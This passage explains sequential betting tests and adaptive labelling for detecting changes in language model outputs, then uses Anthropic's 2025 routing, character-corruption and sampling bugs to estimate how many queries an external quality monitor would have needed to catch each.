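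Betting tests allow the same freedom while still controlling false alarms. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, consider a tester who draws each observation from one of several sources, which could be different prompts. The false-alarm guarantee holds however the tester uses earlier answers to pick the next source. The paper also gives a method that, for very small $\alpha$, needs about as many observations as a tester who knew the most informative source from the start would need.

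Suppose a change moves one of five prompts from 50% to 60% "yes" and doesn't affect the other four. A tester who knew which prompt to send would need about 150 queries. A tester who sent the five prompts in turn would need about 750, even if the bets on the other four lost nothing. An adaptive tester should need a number in between, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, finding the right prompt could take many of the queries that adapting would otherwise save. *Betting against the simulator* applies an adaptive test to an actual language model.

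The most detailed measurements of savings concern human labels. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, consider a developer who wants to know whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. A second language model acts as a judge and predicts the outcome for every prompt, and humans label only some of them. Their method, SOLD, uses the judge's predictions both to correct the estimate and to choose which prompts to label. The table shows how many labels other approaches needed on average, relative to SOLD:

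| How the tester picks prompts | Simulations | Updates tested on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| At random, using the judge to correct the estimate | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Mostly where the judge is uncertain | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Most of the saving came from the judge's predictions. Choosing the prompts adaptively saved roughly another 14% in the simulations and 26% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Adaptive choice saved no API queries, because both versions of the model had to answer every question before labelling began.

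The last row shows that concentrating on prompts where the judge is uncertain can be much worse than picking at random, even though it is the standard way to minimise the variance of an estimate. The tester rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident, so each of those labels has to count for more. One surprising label could then wipe out the tester's wealth, so every bet has to be small. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes the same problem in estimating a new model's accuracy from a few benchmark questions. On some of the paper's synthetic datasets, picking questions at random beat the adaptive rules.

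### The Claude bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a routing bug that began on August 5 initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it peaked at 16% in the worst hour on August 31. A server misconfiguration on August 25 occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers. Around the same time, a change to the sampling code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most likely token.

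User complaints jumped on August 29. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September. That was about four weeks after the routing bug began. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem. The company explains that they weren't sensitive enough, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that scores only the final result can miss them.

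To catch the routing bug, a monitor would have had to detect partial substitution. If every misrouted answer had been recognisable, 18 requests would have given a 95% chance of seeing one at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted. At the original rate of 0.8%, it would have taken about 370. If only one misrouted answer in ten had been recognisable, the same chance would have required about 190 requests at the peak and 3,700 at the original rate. If misrouting had only slightly shifted the frequencies of common answers, the square law would apply, and detecting the bug at 0.8% would have taken about 400 times as many queries as at 16%.

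The requests would also have had to come from separate conversations. Once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so sending 18 messages in one conversation would have been little better than sending one. The number of requests needed also depended on the platform. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, which would have taken at least 1,700 requests to detect. On Google's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%, which would have taken at least 750,000.

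To catch the stray characters, the monitor would have had to scan answers for scripts that didn't belong there. Its chance of finding one depends more on the number of tokens it reads than on the number of queries it sends. If one token in 100,000 is wrong, the monitor needs about 300,000 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing one. That is 600 answers of 500 tokens or 300,000 answers of one token. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

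The missing top token would have been easiest to detect on prompts with one nearly certain answer, where any other answer is suspicious. On a border input, the other tied token would have replaced the missing one and looked like ordinary variation. The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, so a monitor would have had to repeat its prompts at different times of day.

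Anthropic responded by planning to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. But a monitor has to query the product people use. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced new complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a monitor that queried only the API would have found no change, no matter how many queries it sent.
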